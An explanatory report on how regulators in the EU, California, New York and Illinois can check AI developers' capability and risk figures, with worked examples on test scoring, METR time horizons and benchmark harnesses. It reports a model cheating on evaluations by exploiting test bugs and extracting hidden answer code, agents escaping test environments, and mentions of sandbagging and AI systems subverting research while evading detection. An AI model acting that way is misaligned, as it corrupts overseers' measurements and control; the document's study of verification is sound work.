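# Checking the capability and risk figures that AI developers report to regulators

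## What developers must report, and what it means to check it

Companies that train the most advanced AI models report to public authorities on what those models can do and how dangerous they are. The reports consist mostly of summaries, such as a percentage on a test, a rating of "moderate" risk, or a statement that a model stays below some limit. Each summary is based on hundreds or thousands of records, such as test runs, graders' marks and experts' answers. An authority that receives only the summary has to trust the company for the rest. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what developers must report. The laws differ in how much of the underlying record developers must show, and to whom.

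### One test, from transcripts to a verdict

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into computer networks. (The numbers here are invented.) Its staff build 200 tasks, each a simulated network with a secret file on one of the machines, and let the model attempt each task five times. Each of the 1,000 attempts leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what the machines returned. A grading program searches each transcript for the contents of the secret file and records a 1 if it finds them and a 0 if it does not. It records 470 ones, a success rate of 47 percent. The developer's own safety policy requires stronger security once a model succeeds in 50 percent of attempts, so the developer writes to the regulator that the model has not reached the level at which the stronger security applies.

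A unit is the smallest item that a checker can examine separately. In this example, it is one attempt with its transcript and score; in other kinds of evidence, it may be one expert's answer to a survey question or one safety incident. The 47 percent is an aggregate estimate, a single figure or verdict that summarises many units. The sentence to the regulator is also an aggregate estimate, but a coarser one, because a score of 12 percent or 49.9 percent would have led to the same sentence. The transcripts and scores are the unit-level evidence behind both estimates.

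The population of units is everything that should have counted, whether or not the developer reported it. Here it appears to be 1,000 attempts, but nobody can confirm that from those attempts alone. The developer may have run the whole test twice and reported only one run, or dropped some tasks.

The result also depends on elicitation, the effort staff put into making the model succeed. This can include better prompts, more attempts, extra tools and sometimes further training on similar tasks. Much of the effort goes into the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and memory during a test and lets it retry after an error. The same model might score far lower on the same 200 tasks in a harness that stops every attempt after ten minutes. The 50 percent mark is a threshold, the value of a capability or risk estimate at which a duty or safeguard applies. Small differences in the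 result can therefore determine whether a developer faces an expensive obligation. This developer is three percentage points from the threshold, which is equivalent to 30 of the 1,000 scores.

### Four questions for a checker

A regulator who doubts the 47 percent figure can ask whether the units were real, whether they were complete, whether the developer scored and added them correctly, and whether the total measures the risk.

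A transcript is a text file, so a company could invent one, edit one or produce one with a different model. Using a different model can happen without fraud. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a team may test a version from March while the company releases a stronger one from May. All 1,000 transcripts would then be genuine, but they would come from a version the company did not release.

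Completeness is harder to judge from the report alone. Suppose the staff had built 240 tasks and set 40 aside as faulty after seeing the results. If the model had succeeded in 130 of the 200 attempts on those 40 tasks, the full total would be 600 successes in 1,200 attempts, or exactly 50 percent, and the threshold would apply. Reading the 1,000 reported transcripts would not reveal the other 200. The checker needs evidence from outside the report, such as a task list that the developer fixed before testing, or usage logs from the computers that ran the tests. The exclusion might still have been fair, because some tasks really are faulty, but a checker can only decide that by examining the 40 excluded tasks.

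Scoring errors do show in the transcripts. A grading program that searches for an exact string will fail an attempt in which the model stole the file but printed it in another format. Each such attempt is a misstatement, a unit whose reported value differs from the value a correct check would give. If 30 of the 530 recorded failures were misstatements of this kind, the true success rate would be 50 percent. One badly written task can produce five misstatements, because the model attempts each task five times.

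Even if every score is correct, the total depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose the model solved 60 tasks on all five attempts, solved 85 tasks on two of the five, and never solved the remaining 55. That produces the 470 successes and the 47 percent. But the model also solved 145 of the 200 tasks, or 72.5 percent, at least once, and only 60, or 30 percent, in a majority of attempts. A checker who has the scores but not the rule for combining them cannot tell whether the developer applied its rule correctly, or chose the rule after seeing which one kept the model below 50 percent.

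Verification consists of these checks of reality, completeness, scoring and addition, which show that a reported figure follows from real, complete and correctly scored units. Validity is whether even a correctly computed figure measures the capability or risk that people take it to measure. Simulated networks may lack the human defenders of real ones, which would make the test too easy. Criminals may spend months building a better harness than the one the developer's staff built in two weeks, which would make the 47 percent too low. For an attacker who can easily retry, the 72.5 percent is a more relevant figure than the 47 percent. Recomputing the score doesn't resolve any of these problems, so a regulator who has completely verified a figure may still know little about how dangerous the model is.

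### The European Union's Model Report

A legal duty to report can cover the totals, how the developer ran and scored its tests, and the units themselves. The European rules cover all three, though they cover the units only slightly.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act describes the extra duties only briefly, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice with more detail. Companies have a reason to sign it, according to CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology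 at Georgetown University, because EU regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta had said it wouldn't, must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The detailed rules are in the Code's chapter on safety and security. In a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. A signatory must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, by the time it places a model on the EU market. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. If the model is among the signatory's most capable, the signatory must update the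 report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is about to replace it.

The totals in a Model Report are estimates of the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Signatories may express them as a word ("moderate", "critical"), a position in a matrix, or ranges of percentages and euros. They must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Model Report is therefore a risk report, in which a developer argues how large a risk its models pose and presents its evidence. As CSET pointed out, providers set their own levels of acceptable risk, but they have to define them in advance, which keeps them from adjusting the limit when a release is at stake. The Code calls these levels risk tiers and requires them to be measurable. Signatories must also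 leave a safety margin below them to allow for, among other things, weak elicitation. For example, a developer with a score of 47 percent and a limit of 50 would have to explain why a margin of three points is enough.

The Code requires signatories to supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the people likely to misuse the model could get out of it, and the tools the model will probably have in ordinary use. Evaluators must also guard against sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. The evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, requirements that do not divide neatly into verification and validity. The Code's glossary defines internal validity to include large enough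 samples, unbiased human labels and close inspection of outputs, so it covers both good scoring and good test design. External validity is close to plain validity, since it concerns whether results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to report at least five randomly sampled units for each relevant evaluation. Each consists of inputs and outputs, and may be a single answer or a whole transcript. The signatory must also include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and provide "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office later asks. In the invented test above, five would be half of one percent of the transcripts, too few to catch an uncommon error reliably. But the samples'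 stated purpose in the Code is to help outsiders interpret the results, and five transcripts can help a good deal with that. A reader can see what a task looks like, how the model approached it, and whether an attempt marked as a failure failed because the model got stuck or because the harness crashed.

The provision has gaps as a means of verification. The developer makes the random draw, and the Code gives the AI Office no procedure for confirming that it was random. The samples come from evaluations the developer has reported as relevant, so the AI Office cannot use them to discover a test the developer left out. The AI Office can ask for more, but it can get only what the developer has kept. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results, for ten years after a model's release, but the Code does not list raw transcripts among the records to be kept.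 If the AI Office asks for more two years after release, the developer might have only the description.

If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version at once. The interim version contains the justification for going ahead with the release and any new information that changes the general picture of systemic risk. It need not contain the evaluation results or the samples, so the AI Office may be unable to check the justification against them for up to three weeks after a release.

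Total scores also affect how much checking a model gets. Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators, but a model is exempt if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has been through the process. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) of general and risk-specific capability. The developer must also see no new risk scenario and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A score that is too low can therefore help exempt a model from the external evaluation that might have caught the error, although the other conditions limit how far a developer could rely on this.

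Incident reports are a different sort of evidence, because each one describes a single incident. A signatory that learns of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send the AI Office an initial report with the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model concerned. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The signatory can send the root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

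The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. CSET criticised this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny.

### Summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish information. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,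 or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its thresholds. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can meet these duties with totals and a description of methods, and need not publish transcripts or even a table of scores. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, if it explains the redaction and keeps the unredacted information for five years.

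Developers also use powerful models internally, sometimes long before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the state receives these summaries. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed the assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential.

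The statute prohibits false statements rather than requiring routine checks of the summaries. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. A company that invented its 470 successes would therefore break the law, but one that reported an equally wrong 47 percent because nobody had noticed a fault in the grading program probably would not.

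Critical safety incidents are the only individual cases that Californian developers must report. They must do so within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legislature's definition is narrow. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. A model that broke out of a test environment and hurt nobody would generally count only if it had deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state's yearly totals, which begin in January 2027, will omit anything outside this definition.

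New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law, but that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. Like California's law, the act covers models above 10^26 operations. It excludes companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also include summaries of risk assessments and the role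 of third parties, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a commercial bill tracker and so a weaker authority than the statute. New York therefore requires totals and some account of methods, as California does. The new office may ask for more, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on disclosure by large developers and on rulemaking.

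Both legislatures considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement. According to another committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act also required audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

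### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out this audit as the point where Illinois goes beyond California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The rest of the Act follows the pattern of the other two states, requiring a published framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports.

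Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit covers the developer's compliance, however, and it is less clear how far it will verify the figures. An auditor might confirm that a company ran the cyber test its framework promised, compared the result with the threshold and published a summary, without opening any of the 1,000 transcripts. The auditor might equally decide that attesting to compliance requires recomputing the score. The Act also regulates auditors' access and the retention and publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the auditor has a legal basis for requesting records. Of the three state laws, only this one gives an outsider a regular opportunity to look at units such as transcripts, but developers still have to publish only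 totals and methods.

### The Commission's power to ask and to test

The European Commission can go beyond the documents that developers volunteer. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. These powers apply to companies whether or not they signed the Code.

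Requests for information come first. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, or "any additional information" that it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The phrase "any additional information" seems broad enough to cover all 1,000 transcripts of a test, the grading program and the list of tasks that the developer excluded, provided that the Commission can explain why it needs them. The fines for incomplete answers are especially important because they penalize the omission that five random samples cannot reveal, though the Commission would still have to discover it.

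If such information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board first and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out the tests.

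Unlike a check of the developer's records, an evaluation of this kind produces new results. If the AI Office ran the same 200 tasks and got 60 percent, the developer's 47 percent could still be correct, because the Office might have built a better harness or allowed more time. To find out why the figures differ, the Office would also need the developer's transcripts and settings, which is a reason to use both powers together.

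In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how much access to a model the Commission may request. It may ask for access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, and for the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Providers must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, so a slow or heavily filtered connection would not satisfy a request. The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's activity. A developer that could read the Commission's test prompts could train its next model on them, which would make later results worthless. In urgent cases, on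 first evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the AI Office could engage with providers only informally until August. From then on, it could compel them. In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but the same spokesperson could not say whether any access would follow, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had already tested Mythos directly.

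### The first requests, August to November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. One set went to providers of general-purpose models and covered safety and security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Virkkunen later said the safety questions covered what the companies had in place and how they used outside experts, which are mainly matters of method.

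Incidents soon drew attention to the units. During the summer, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and into other organisations' systems. In September the Commission said it was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

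On Friday 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen described the questions to journalists in Lisbon, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. The Commission had read the incident reports that the Act required the companies to file, but it lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had taken place in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

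The AI Office thus knew of individual incidents but could not tell what share of all incidents they made up. Fuller reports on those incidents would not have revealed that share. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, in which case even a developer's honest and complete answer could give too low a count.

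## How test results become one capability figure

A capability score requires more rules than an incident count, for which the AI Office mainly needs to define an incident. Testers have to decide which tasks to include, how many attempts to allow, which harness to use, how to score an attempt, which results to exclude and how much weight to give each task. Two competent teams can make different choices and report very different figures for the same model.

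### From single runs to a score

Testers start by choosing tasks, and this choice largely sets the difficulty of the test. Once they have run the model and scored its attempts, they remove results they consider invalid, such as those from a task with a wrong answer key. They usually combine the rest in a weighted mean:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s₁ is the share of successful attempts on the first task, w₁ is the weight of that task, and n is the number of tasks. If all the weights are equal, S is the ordinary average.

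Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team gives a model 100 tasks and ten attempts at each. The log has 1,000 lines, each with a task number, an attempt number and a score, and 300 of the scores are ones. The model solved 55 tasks at least once and failed every attempt at the other 45. The team inspects those 45 and concludes that 21 are faulty because a file the model needed was missing.

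The team can now report that the model succeeded in 30 percent of attempts (300 of 1,000), or that it solved 55 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts. The team can also drop the 21 faulty tasks and report a success rate of 38 percent (300 of 790 attempts). All three figures are accurate if the team was right about the faults. But if the threshold is 35 percent, the first figure puts the model below it and the other two put it above.

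A reader who has only one of these totals cannot work out the others. If the model had the same 30 percent chance on every task, it would solve about 97 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. The actual figure is 55 percent because the successes cluster on certain tasks. The number of attempts also matters, since a model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten.

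Weighting the tasks can change the result again. Suppose 36 of the 100 tasks are variants of one problem, and the model solves each variant in half its attempts. Those variants account for 180 of the 300 successes. To stop one problem from dominating the score, the team could give each variant a weight of one sixth (1 divided by the square root of 36) and every other task a weight of 1. The variants then count as six tasks instead of 36, and the score falls from 30 to 21 percent.

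To recompute these totals, an outsider needs the log of all 1,000 scores, the list of excluded tasks and the weights.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports a model's capability as a length of time instead of a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, with a set of 170 tasks. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human needs, at which a model's chance of success drops to a given level.

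In a March 2026 post on the statistics behind the measure, METR (2026) described a set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR takes the length of each task from the times of people who completed it, or from a researcher's estimate if nobody did. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, which produces roughly 1,800 passes and failures. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success p for a task of length t:

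p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, weighting each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, as in the invented example. The value h is the 50 percent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The value β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the curve predicts a 67 percent success rate on five-hour tasks and 33 percent on 20-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, is then 2.5 hours. If β were 0.5 instead, it would be under 40 minutes. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably do ten hours of human work. It also does not mean that the model runs for ten hours.

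The fitted curve can produce horizons that seem at odds with the test results. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and replaced its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This improved the record but lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50 percent for longer. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* describes an earlier case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in almost 60 percent of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but got a horizon of only 59 minutes, because it solved nothing in the range from two to four hours. METR (2026) explained in a January post on the measure's limitations that the 50 and 80 percent horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. The 80 percent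 horizon is therefore not a separate check on the 50 percent one.

The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few research engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can move the result. The task lengths are also uncertain, as METR calculated that 80 percent of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Harnesses can vary between models too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that METR slightly modified its harness for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview.

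### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's standard rule is to mark cheating attempts as failures. Under this rule, the estimated 50 percent horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

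Cheating does not solve the task, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Counting the attempt as a success rewards a real skill, but not the one the task was built to measure. Discarding it seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Two of them are far above 16 hours, the longest horizon its task set can reliably measure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR still judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System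 Card* (2026) also places the model below the lower "High" threshold. Recomputing the horizon would not check METR's judgment, because METR based it on other evidence.

METR also did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR wrote that this review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

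To recompute the three horizons, an outsider needs the result of every attempt, whether it was labeled as cheating, and the length and family of every task. Checking the labels requires the transcripts. Most of the tasks are private, so METR could show the full material only in confidence. Outsiders who have only overall success rates can use a simpler approximation. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it usually came within 25 percent of the full method on METR's own tasks, though METR encouraged researchers to report results for individual tasks where possible. The approximation would help little for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the treatment of cheating changes the horizon by a factor of more than 20 and also changes the success rates that the approximation uses.

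### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. Its maker, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

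| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the model's best results on the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, respectively. They come from different effort settings, but effort explains little of the gap. At the same "max" setting, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 percent, and even with no reasoning effort the model scores higher on the Provider Adapter than it does at any setting on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter score also cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

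OpenAI had found a similar effect in its previous model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its models in its products. The company has an interest in the higher score, but its argument fits the EU Code's requirement that elicitation at least match the tools a model will probably have in ordinary use. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

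Comparisons between models are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the comparison credited Astra with a gain that came partly from the harness.

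The games are deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result. An outsider with the games and a list of the model's moves could replay the moves and confirm which levels the model completed. Recomputing the score also requires the human results, because the benchmark measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An outsider could not examine the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, because even ARC Prize does not see it.

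### AI's share of AI research

Regulators and developers also want to know how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show this and that it takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. Each unit of evidence is then a piece of a staff member's daily work, which no tester designed and which has no answer key.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while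 a human supervises. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from internal work records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack.

More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two thirds of it was at AL3. The 26 percent depends heavily on how the rating model separates close direction from supervision. If it had rated one in ten of the AL3 items as AL4 instead, the index would have been about 32 percent. A human rater could also confuse the two levels, but a single model that rates everything may repeat the error throughout the records.

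Press reports made some of the figures less precise. Anthropic had also disclosed how much computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for all AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the computing power for the part that AI drives. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* combined the two shares into a single range of 6 to 12 percent and described the work as safety monitoring, without explaining that one share covers all of the research and the other only part of it.

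An outsider could recompute the index only with the list of work items, each item's rating, and the weights used to combine the ratings. The weights matter because a share of tasks can differ greatly from a share of hours. To check the ratings, the outsider would also need the Slack messages and other records behind them, and the instructions given to the rating model. Few companies would publish such material. But Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, and they could rate some of the same items again.

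*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this kind of automation and its effects, using tests, staff surveys, operating records and company accounts. One of the simplest is the capital share of research spending, which is the percentage of a company's research and development spending that goes to computing. The share should rise as AI takes over work that the company used to pay people for. An auditor could verify it fairly easily by recomputing it from invoices and payroll records. But its validity as a measure of automation is doubtful because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it could also rise if computing became more expensive or the company used it wastefully.

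To check a company's count of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert its research, an outsider would need a description of each incident, an explanation of how the company detected it, and the rule for deciding what counts as an incident. Even then, the count could be far too low, because an AI system may try to avoid detection.

Chan and colleagues recommended that governments develop confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They named four promising candidates: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share. Their reason is commercial, since a breakdown of computing power, for instance, would show competitors how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them.

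An industry-wide aggregate protects this information but makes checking harder. If one of four companies understated its capital share by 20 percentage points, a simple average of the four would fall by only five points, and nobody could trace the error from the published average. Chan and colleagues also warned that adding up companies' figures could mislead, since companies may define their categories differently. A government could avoid part of the problem by collecting each company's figures and records in confidence and publishing only the total. Chan and colleagues conceded that figures that companies collect themselves might be difficult to verify, and that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention. They suggested that independent organisations corroborate the results or collect the data.

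None of these figures directly shows whether a model has reached a threshold that triggers safeguards. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which Chan and colleagues quote, is an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. No formula converts a time horizon of 11 hours, or a 26 percent share of AI-led work, into that effect, so someone has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

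### Standards for describing a test

Because so many choices affect a total, researchers have tried to standardise how developers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this checklist, a developer must explain which threat the test relates to and give an example question with a response. The developer must state the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the elicitation and the safeguards active during the test. It must also report the number of runs, typical scores and their uncertainty, and compare the model with humans or explain why it did not. Finally, it must state which results would have changed its conclusion and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

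Details of such tests could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues therefore allow developers to leave sensitive details out of a public report if they show those details to an independent third party and include a statement from that party.

Evaluation Cards cover AI tests more generally and combine existing public records instead of asking developers to fill in a new form. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) centers on a path from a broad claim to a specific score. For example, the path leads from a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the accuracy score that the company Artificial Analysis published for the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family. Each card also shows whether settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it differ.

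Reuel and colleagues applied this scheme to about 100,000 public results. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers had supplied none of these settings, and outside evaluators had supplied 16.6 percent on average. Most pairs of model and benchmark (98.2 percent) had results from only one party. In just over half of the 181 cases where several organisations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold.

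The benchmarks were also poorly documented, with a median completeness of 10.7 percent. This finding is weaker than the others because much of the documentation came from an automatic tool whose records matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The low median therefore probably reflects gaps in the tool's coverage as well as in what people had published. The survey also covered only public results, and a confidential Model Report to the AI Office may contain much more.

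Better descriptions would help regulators, but even a complete description can accompany a wrong figure. McCaslin and colleagues stated that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. They added that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate the results, because the model version, the harness or the questions may be private.

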